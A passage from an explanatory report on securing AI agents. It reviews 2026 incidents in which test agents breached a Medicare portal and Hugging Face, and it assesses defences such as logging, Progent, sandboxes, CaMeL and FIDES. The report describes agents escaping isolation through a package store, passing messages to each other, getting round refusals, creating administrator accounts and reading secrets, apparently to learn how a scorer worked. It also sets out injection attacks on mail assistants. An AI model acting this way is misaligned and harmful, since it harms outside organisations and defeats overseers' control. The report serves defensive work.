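A hash chain can't reveal a call that was never logged or a record that was false when written, because it protects only what the software wrote down. A chain built over the spoofed transcripts would have passed every check. Finding these errors requires comparing the log with a record from another source. For example, if the mail server lists 41 messages from the assistant and the invocation log lists 40, one call never reached the log.

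OpenAI used this kind of comparison to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. Each company already had part of the evidence in its records, and comparing them showed that both were probably investigating the same attack.

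### The Medicare portal: eight weeks before anyone looked

The incidents of 2026 show how quickly companies find harmful calls in their records, and a company looking for a hijacked agent's call faces the same search. The agents exceeded their scope while working on tasks their developers had given them. No outsider had planted an instruction, so the incidents were not prompt injections and provide no evidence of how often injections succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did act on requests from other agents, which is closer to injection, but those requests came from the same company's tests.

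In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures, not patients' histories. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

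Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the dates from OpenAI's account and press reports:

- 18 June: the agent gets into the portal.
- Mid-August: OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.
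- 11 September: someone at the agency reads the email.
- 15 September: the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity.

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach, and the agency read it a day later. For about eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI had found the activity. For nearly four more weeks, the company knew but had not told the agency, a delay that better detection could not have shortened. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

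OpenAI seems to have recorded enough data to reconstruct what the agent did. Its email named the affected statistics page and a report file, and explained that the agent had made the server run instructions sent through a public form. But the company did not look at the data until another incident gave it a reason to.

Australian government systems also failed to detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way round, and that the inquiry would examine why the breach was missed. David C hoped logs would give this kind of early warning of injection, but a run of refused requests is only useful as a warning if someone checks for it.

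Anthropic's case also took months to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest breach, which is an upper limit on the detection delay because it includes any time the company spent investigating after it found out.

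### Hugging Face: staff saw the warnings and let the tests continue

OpenAI had a different problem before the Hugging Face attack, because people read several of the signals in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how the agents used the shared package store to exchange messages and reach outside websites, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet.

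| Date in 2026 | What the records showed | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal OpenAI team | The agents went on doing both in June |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account in the package store | OpenAI's incident responders | They rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
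| 11–13 July | An intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | It cut off the attackers' access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving the package store's identities | OpenAI's incident responders | They began stopping the tests that day |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. The on-call staff identified the message board and understood that the agents were using the package store to move around the network, but they evidently had no rule requiring them to stop a test when agents did this. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the messages were.

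The alert that finally started the response was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended. If those agents had been harder to detect, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack much later, or from Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads models' reasoning and actions during tests. The company aims to have it notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement after it knew what the agents had done, so the claim deserves somewhat less weight. The new rule for pausing may matter more than the monitor, since the staff who received the June alert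 already knew enough to stop the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more successful use of logs. The company collects security events from across its organization and uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. It found the intrusion by looking at several of those signals together. Even so, the attack ran through a weekend, and the company later said the attackers were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

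### What the logs could establish afterwards

Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It used language models to rebuild the timeline and find the stolen credentials, and says that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had safety filters that blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack data from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

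The agents' actions alone did not show why the attack happened. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), infers that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Assaraf argues that companies do not need a model's reasoning to hold an agent to account, and he is probably right about establishing the damage. But a company has to know the cause to prevent a repeat, and for an injection the most important evidence would be the text the agent had read.

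Even OpenAI's full transcripts had gaps. They included approximate start and end times for each agent but not the time of each action, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against exact times for 20 calls. Container resets had also erased short stretches of activity. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

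The three investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits over six days to read the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that took time to find. Few companies could do this routinely, although most would have far less to read.

### Agents act in seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as dating them from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, which works out at one action every 22 seconds on average. At that pace, agents would complete about 80 more actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for notifying its staff. The attack was also much faster than average at times. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset at 04:35, and Hugging Face's server had returned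 confidential settings by 04:38.

The response on 19 July shows what agents can do before responders act on an alert. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read the 956 secrets, took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created an administrator account for themselves.

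The guidance from Amazon Web Services and SANS therefore recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold. The threshold is hard to set. The specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning any rules, and Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents are running throughout that period. A loose threshold misses small thefts, while a strict one produces more false alarms than reviewers can check.

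A circuit breaker would do little to protect the first invoice, because the theft takes a single call and nobody can recall the email. It could still protect other users. Suppose an attacker sends the same message to 10,000 mailboxes and it hijacks 20 agents, one every 24 minutes over an eight-hour day. If the company detects the first theft and deletes the message from every mailbox within half an hour, the attacker gets only two invoices. If it takes until the next day, the attacker gets all 20. An invocation log is therefore most valuable against attacks that unfold over many steps or many victims. When a single call does the damage, the defender has to rely on stopping that call before it runs.

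### How long the law requires companies to keep logs

The EU AI Act will make logging compulsory for some agents. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

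These duties apply to uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. An assistant that only handles someone's email would usually fall outside them. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

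The three articles set no deadline for reading the logs, so a company could comply and still take months to notice a breach. Keeping logs for six months is still a sensible minimum for any agent that can send data out or change other people's systems. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, its review in mid-August would have found no trace of what happened on 18 June.

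## Restricting permissions, credentials and network access

An agent with no permission to send mail cannot forward an invoice from the mailbox, whereas neither a log nor a monitor can guarantee that the invoice stays there. The hard part is deciding in advance which permissions the agent needs.

Narisetty and colleagues trace this approach to two works from the 1970s. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for secure computers. One is least privilege, giving each program only the permissions its job requires. Another is to refuse anything that no rule allows, so that an omitted rule blocks a harmless action instead of permitting a harmful one. James Anderson's 1972 study set the standard for the reference monitor, a mechanism that enforces such limits.

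For an agent, the natural place for this check is between the model and its tools. The agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and ordinary code can read each call's name and arguments. A policy check there can come close to Anderson's standard if the agent has no other route to the tools and cannot edit the check, and if its code is short enough for a person to read in full.

### Rules on tool names and arguments

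Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a policy check of this kind. Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool, and it can set conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed recipient. When the agent proposes a call, the code works through these steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the rules that forbid calls, and refuses the call if one of them matches.
3. It tests the rules that allow calls, and runs the tool if one of them matches.
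4. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

By default, the agent then gets an error message with the reason, so it can carry on with the user's task.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise her inbox and email the summary to her accountant. A policy for this request needs only three rules (in a simplified form of Progent's notation):

```
allow read_inbox
allow search_emails
allow send_email when to == "accountant@example.com"
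                  and attachments.length == 0
```

This is what the policy does with five calls that the assistant might propose:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Runs | The first rule allows it |
| Forward the invoice to the stranger | Refused | No rule allows forwarding |
| Send the invoice's text to the stranger in a new email | Refused | The recipient is not the accountant |
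| Send the accountant an email with the invoice attached | Refused | The email has an attachment |
| Send the accountant a summary that includes "our supplier has a new bank account", with the stranger's account number | Runs | The recipient is right, and no rule covers the wording |

The last call could harm the user more than a leaked invoice would. A rule can specify the recipient, but it can't list every acceptable sentence in a summary. If the user wants to read the summary on screen, the third rule is unnecessary, and removing it prevents the assistant from sending any email.

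A company can also refuse tool calls by default without using Progent. Help Net Security reports that the specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute call this the most critical design pattern for agent security and suggest two existing rule engines for it, Cedar and Open Policy Agent.

### Letting a model write the rules

The right rules differ for each request, so nobody can write them all by hand. Progent has a language model write the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The model does this before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written, so an injection cannot influence the initial policy.

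Some user requests do not contain enough information to determine which permissions the agent will need. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. But one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent therefore encounters both legitimate and malicious reasons for new permissions in emails.

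Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy but does not trust the proposal. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy takes effect without approval only if the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient meets this condition, but adding a tool for sending email requires approval, either from a person or under settings chosen beforehand. An injection that manipulates the rule-writing model can therefore lead it to propose new permissions, but cannot add them without approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

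### What Progent blocked

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

However, these tests approved every new permission automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not affect the results, which mainly reflect how well GPT-4o writes rules. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% when used without updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every proposed expansion, the rate fell to 0%. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of real ones.

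The AgentDojo figures also leave out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because the agent needs permission to choose a hotel.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that hostile tool outputs could lead the rule-writing model to loosen the policy. Shi and colleagues had tried three such attacks with automatic approval switched on, including an injection with instructions to allow every tool. The attack success rate rose only slightly.

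### An independent test on a weaker model

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the study three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack meant to get the rule-writing model to allow the harmful action by describing it as a necessary step that is already authorised.

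| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

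Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its undefended level, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about fifteen times as many model calls. In the banking setting, Progent stopped most of the attacks without lowering task completion. In the office suite, it halved task completion and had no successful attacks to prevent, because every injection had already failed against the undefended model. Excluding the office suite, the average attack success rate fell from about 39% to 6%.

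The 2.6% figure is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The researchers suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. They wrote that wording by hand and did not run an automated search for a better version. The agent was a weak model, the study has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent-security tools.

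They also warn that researchers have mostly tested Progent and similar defences against fixed attacks, as they once did with text detectors. Progent's check should be harder to beat than a detector, because it is ordinary code that applies its rules however an attack is worded. An attacker has to get the rules changed or reach the goal through calls the rules already allow. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks support this view, since they succeeded against Progent in at most 11% of cases. Narisetty and colleagues say the next test should be an attack that uses only permitted calls.

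### When the request does not reveal which tools are needed

Progent has little downside when a request makes clear which tools the task needs, as most AgentDojo requests do. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes and also require the agent to follow a harmless third-party instruction, such as one on a checkout page to log in first.

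With GPT-4o on these tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. But the share of tasks completed with no attack present fell from 53.3% to 6.7%, or from 32 tasks to four. The low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a useful defence, because an agent that can do almost nothing can't carry out many attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, completion fell less, from 51.7% to 25.0%.

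These tasks give the agent an average of 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and the rule-writing model often failed to grant the right ones. Li and colleagues found that the mistakes built up over a long task until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. Progent therefore suits an agent with narrow, repetitive duties much better than a general assistant.

Simpler rules may disrupt fewer harmless tasks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model write a plan for each AgentDojo request, then replayed recorded runs to see which calls different kinds of rule would stop. A plain list of the tools each request needed gave most of the protection. The full set of rules, which also restricted arguments and the order of calls, reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks.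 The rules on order caused the most false alarms.

Dropping those rules and letting the agent read the user's own data freely gave an attack success rate of 4.3%. Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, reports that this version blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks. However, the 4.3% applies only if the system withholds flagged calls as well as blocked ones. The remaining rules flagged or blocked a call in 27.6% of harmless tasks, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 4.3%. These results also come from replays, which don't show whether an agent refused one call would find another route.

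Even if an agent's other reading tools are unrestricted, the one that fetches web pages needs the same limits as a tool that sends messages, because the agent can put stolen data in the address it requests.

### Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents

A check on tool calls is not enough for an agent that can run shell commands. Once the check has allowed a script, it has no control over the other programs that the script starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on every process inside it. NVIDIA's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, considers the first three limits in this table mandatory and recommends the fourth:

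| Limit | Attacks it stops |
|---|---|
| Outbound connections only to approved destinations | Sending source code or keys to an attacker, or giving the attacker remote control of the computer |
| No writing outside the project folder | Changing files that run automatically when the developer opens a terminal, or replacing a program such as Python with a malicious copy |
| No changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project folder | Adding commands that the agent's software later runs outside the sandbox, or leaving instructions that steer future sessions |
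| No secrets in the agent's environment | Stealing passwords and access tokens |

A gap in one limit can weaken another. A sandbox with no network access can still be dangerous if a hijacked agent can edit a configuration file, because the edit may cause a command to run later, outside the sandbox, where the network is available. If the project is shared, the edit can also reach every colleague who copies it. NVIDIA therefore advises that only the developer should change these files, by hand, and that the software should not offer an option to approve such changes by the agent.

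Even looking up a domain name can leak data, because an attacker who runs the domain's name server receives every name looked up under it. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to trusted servers. It also advises asking the developer about each unapproved outbound connection separately, because a hijacked agent could use an approval that covers later connections.

These limits make agents less capable. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve coding agents 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then under a strict policy. The policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to about 205 listed domains. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible. Without those seven, success rates fell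 by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

When the sandbox blocked the agents, they rarely gave up and usually looked for workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code. Most of the extra failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. A company should therefore set time and spending limits based on tests inside the sandbox.

A company can also predict which work will suffer in the sandbox. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked there, the average success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could replay some finished work in the sandbox to find out which tools to install in advance and which domains to approve. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how the limits affected the agents' work, not how well they stop attacks. Their sandbox also let agents read files anywhere, so it protected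 files against changes but not against theft.

### Credentials

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on one computer. The agent's credentials determine what it can do on other systems, such as a mail server or a customer database. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and their tools, notes that developers often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks succeed. The mail assistant might hold a token that can read, send and delete mail, although summarising only requires reading. With a read-only token, the mail server would reject any attempt to forward the invoice, even if the policy check had a mistake.

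Agents sometimes use permissions their tasks do not require. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that a wide range of models chose more powerful tools than they needed, or switched to them after a temporary failure. Unnecessary permissions are therefore a risk even without an attacker.

A developer can also let an agent use a secret that it cannot read. For example, a proxy outside the sandbox can add an access token to each request after the agent sends it. A hijacked agent then has no token to steal, but it can still make any request the proxy accepts, so the token should have narrow permissions.

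The Amazon Web Services and SANS specialists give further advice on what credentials should reach, as Help Net Security reports:

- An agent working for a user should be able to retrieve only the records that the user could open herself. The database should apply her permissions before any results reach the model, because a prompt that tells the model to keep records private is easy to override.
- Backups should be in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach, so that a hijacked agent that deletes the data cannot delete the copies too.
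- No single agent should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. A mail assistant usually has all three, but it can lose the last one while it summarises.

When an agent misbehaves, specialists advise revoking its credentials, ending its sessions and blocking its outbound connections at the same time. This is much easier if each agent has its own credential, since revoking a shared one stops every agent that uses it.

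### Networks with an overlooked exit

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got online through a package store they had permission to use, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during misconfigured tests. A defender who relies on isolation has to check that the limits hold.

Davidovich and colleagues ran automatic checks before each test. The checks attempted forbidden actions, then tried ways around the limits, such as connecting to an IP address instead of a domain name or connecting through a second program. They also confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required check failed, the test did not start. The network proxy ran under an account that the agent could not control, and it looked up the IP address behind each approved domain so that an approved name could not lead into the company's private network.

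Checks like these would reveal a missing firewall rule but would probably miss an exit like OpenAI's package store, unless someone thought to try sending a request through it. The defender should find out what else each approved destination can contact and who can read the data it receives. A site where anyone can open an account is a possible exit, because a hijacked agent could upload files to the attacker's account there.

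### Mistakes in rules that a model writes

A policy check enforces whatever rules it is given, including wrong ones. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model translate 372 written access policies into code for Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results were correct. A process that broke each policy into parts, checked them and tested the finished code raised this to 50.3%. Not every failure was a security hole, because a rule also had to pass a style check to count as correct.

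For 62.5% of the policies that included a prohibition, the single-prompt version failed to produce one that worked. That figure could come from as few as eight policies (five failures in eight), so the true rate is uncertain. Progent refuses calls by default, and in such a system a missing prohibition matters only if another rule allows too much.

A dropped condition is more dangerous in a rule that allows an action, because it makes the rule too broad. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy give the example of a policy for "the assigned nurse" that becomes a rule for every nurse. Similarly, permission to email one accountant could become permission to email anyone at the firm. Progent's solver would not catch this mistake in the initial policy, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with.

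*ActGov* (2026) describes a more cautious process in which the model only proposes rules. A solver checks the proposed rules against fixed security requirements, and an administrator reviews them before they take effect. This is practical for standing rules that change a few times a year, but an administrator can't review a new policy for every request.

### Harm through permitted calls

Correct rules can still allow a harmful call. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to her manager, but the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory instead. A rule that allows email to any company address would allow this one. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested 50 calls like this, with a wrong value from a trusted source, in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their simplified version of Progent's rules allowed 39 (78%). The real Progent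 can limit a rule to a single recipient, so it might do better if the model that writes the rules identifies the right one.

They also built a system that compares each recipient, file path and web address with what the user asked for, and it blocked all 50. But they gave the system a correct list of what each user wanted. In real use, a model would have to work that out from the request, and any mistakes it made would carry over into the check.

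Even this system let through 24 of 32 attacks that changed only the content of a permitted call, including all those that altered an email's subject line, a calendar event's description or the text of a file. The false bank details in the accountant's summary are the same kind of attack. No rule about recipients can stop that email, but the accountant's payment software could refuse to pay any account not already on file for the supplier.

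## Separating models, and keeping model weights out of reach

A permission check can be based on an email's recipient, but it has no record of where the agent got the address. If an attacker supplied the address, the agent can still send an invoice to the wrong person through a call that the rules allow. One way to prevent this is to split the work between two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text.

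Engineers use "isolating the model" to mean both dividing work between separate models and guarding the files that hold a model's weights (its parameters) against theft. Dividing the work protects the user's mail and money, whereas guarding the weights protects the company that owns the model and does nothing to stop a hijacked assistant from forwarding an invoice.

### The dual-model pattern

The division dates from 2023, when Willison proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs between them and stores text under variable names. For the request "Summarise my inbox", it would work like this:

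1. The privileged model asks for the emails. The controller fetches them, stores them as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the emails to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

The stranger's instruction to forward the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. The privileged model doesn't receive the summary, because a summary can contain the instruction. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

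Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single mistake that passes a stranger's text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

The dual-model pattern also has a gap that Willison had not noticed. An attacker can change a value used in the plan even when the plan itself is correct. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the latest invoice to her accountant, whose address is in an email about her tax return. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has also sent a message about the tax return, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the invoice there.

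Debenedetti and colleagues described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), together with a system called CaMeL that closes it. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before anyone has read an email. For the accountant's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
message = find_email("tax return")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", message)
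invoice = get_latest_invoice()
forward(invoice, to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It attaches tags to every value that record where the value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. When one value is computed from another, the tags carry over:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| message | An email from an outsider | The user and the sender |
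| address | The same email, through the quarantined model | The user and the sender |
| invoice | The user's mailbox | The user and the supplier |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter passes the call and its tags to a policy check, which allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy accepts only recipients that the user typed or that are in her contacts. The address came from an outsider's email, so the check denies the call, and the system refuses it or asks the user. The attacker can change the address but not its tag, because the interpreter sets the tag from the steps that produced the value.

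The original attack fails even earlier, because the program for "Summarise my inbox" has no line that sends mail and nothing in the inbox can add one.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that separating the models can improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planning model then never receives the user's emails.

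### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No injection succeeded within the threat model that CaMeL's developers set. With CaMeL, the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so model fees would be about 2.8 times as high.

CaMeL also takes more work to install than a tool-call check such as Progent. A developer can add Progent to an existing agent but has to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL's interpreter. Someone then has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

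The planning model must also write programs that work. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The programs they wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of episodes, and the agents completed only 27.2% of tasks under attack. A company running its agent on a small private model should therefore not expect anything near 77%.

Nakayama proposes a simpler system for such models. Before the agent reads any tool output, CapLite fixes the calls that will change something. It runs each one only if the user's request states every argument that determines whom or what the call affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo episodes, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. Agents completed 29.0% of tasks, about the same share as with CaMeL. CapLite would block the accountant's invoice even without an attacker, because the user's request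 doesn't include the address.

### FIDES: labels that spread with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the agent works step by step as usual, without a program written in advance. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

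When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only people who may read every input may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya, with a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is not yet authorised to see those figures. A reply based on both emails can go only to people allowed to read both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

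FIDES checks the labels before each call. It blocks a consequential call, such as a payment, if anything untrusted influenced the call, and it blocks any call that would send data to someone outside the data's list of readers. Once the mail assistant has read the stranger's message, its whole context is untrusted, so FIDES blocks the call to forward the invoice.

Legitimate calls fail for the same reason. A single email from outside would stop the agent from sending anything for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore uses variables, a technique taken from the dual-model pattern. When a tool returns data that would make the context's labels stricter, the software stores it and gives the model only a variable name. The model can still read any trusted parts of the same result, such as a timestamp. It can also query a quarantined model about the hidden text, or open the variable and accept the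 stricter labels.

Costa and colleagues tested these parts separately on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are simple averages over its four settings, with no attack present:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

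The label checks stopped every attack but halved the share of tasks completed, and hiding data in variables recovered only part of the loss. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent has the same checks. FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no defence.

A better model narrows the gap. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model, instead of 41%, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Both models are old, so the loss with a current one is probably smaller.

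The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This meant that no attack in the test could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company labelling its own data can't do the same, because it has no list of future attacks. The zeros also exclude three cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks on FIDES. The researchers read such cases and attributed them to scoring errors, actions the policy allows, and attacks that changed only text.

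### When a stranger's text has to decide the action

CaMeL and FIDES work best when the user's request determines the plan, but many requests do not. For example, if a user asks an assistant to read her last three emails and add any meeting request to her calendar, the emails determine whether there is anything to add.

About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this by Costa and colleagues' classification, including 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of those, as its designers intended. Li and colleagues, who looked for tasks that require a change of plan, counted six.

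Their partial solution limits how much information from untrusted text reaches the planning model. The planning model sends the quarantined model a query about whether the emails contain a meeting request, and the software accepts only "yes" or "no", so the answer can't carry an instruction to forward an invoice. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

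The attacker still controls the answer. This does little harm with a calendar, since anyone may ask for a meeting. But if the user has asked the agent to update a supplier's bank details when the supplier reports a change, an attacker could redirect the supplier's payments by getting the quarantined model to answer "yes" and extract a new account number. A yes-or-no question is therefore safe only if the user would let any stranger trigger the action. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above are no evidence of how well it works.

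Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective because they suppress what the agent reads, which existing benchmarks rarely penalise. They tested eight defences on AgentPI, a benchmark they built with five kinds of task in which the agent must act on what it finds. No defence was secure, useful and fast at once. Defences that restrict actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent could not do complex tasks.

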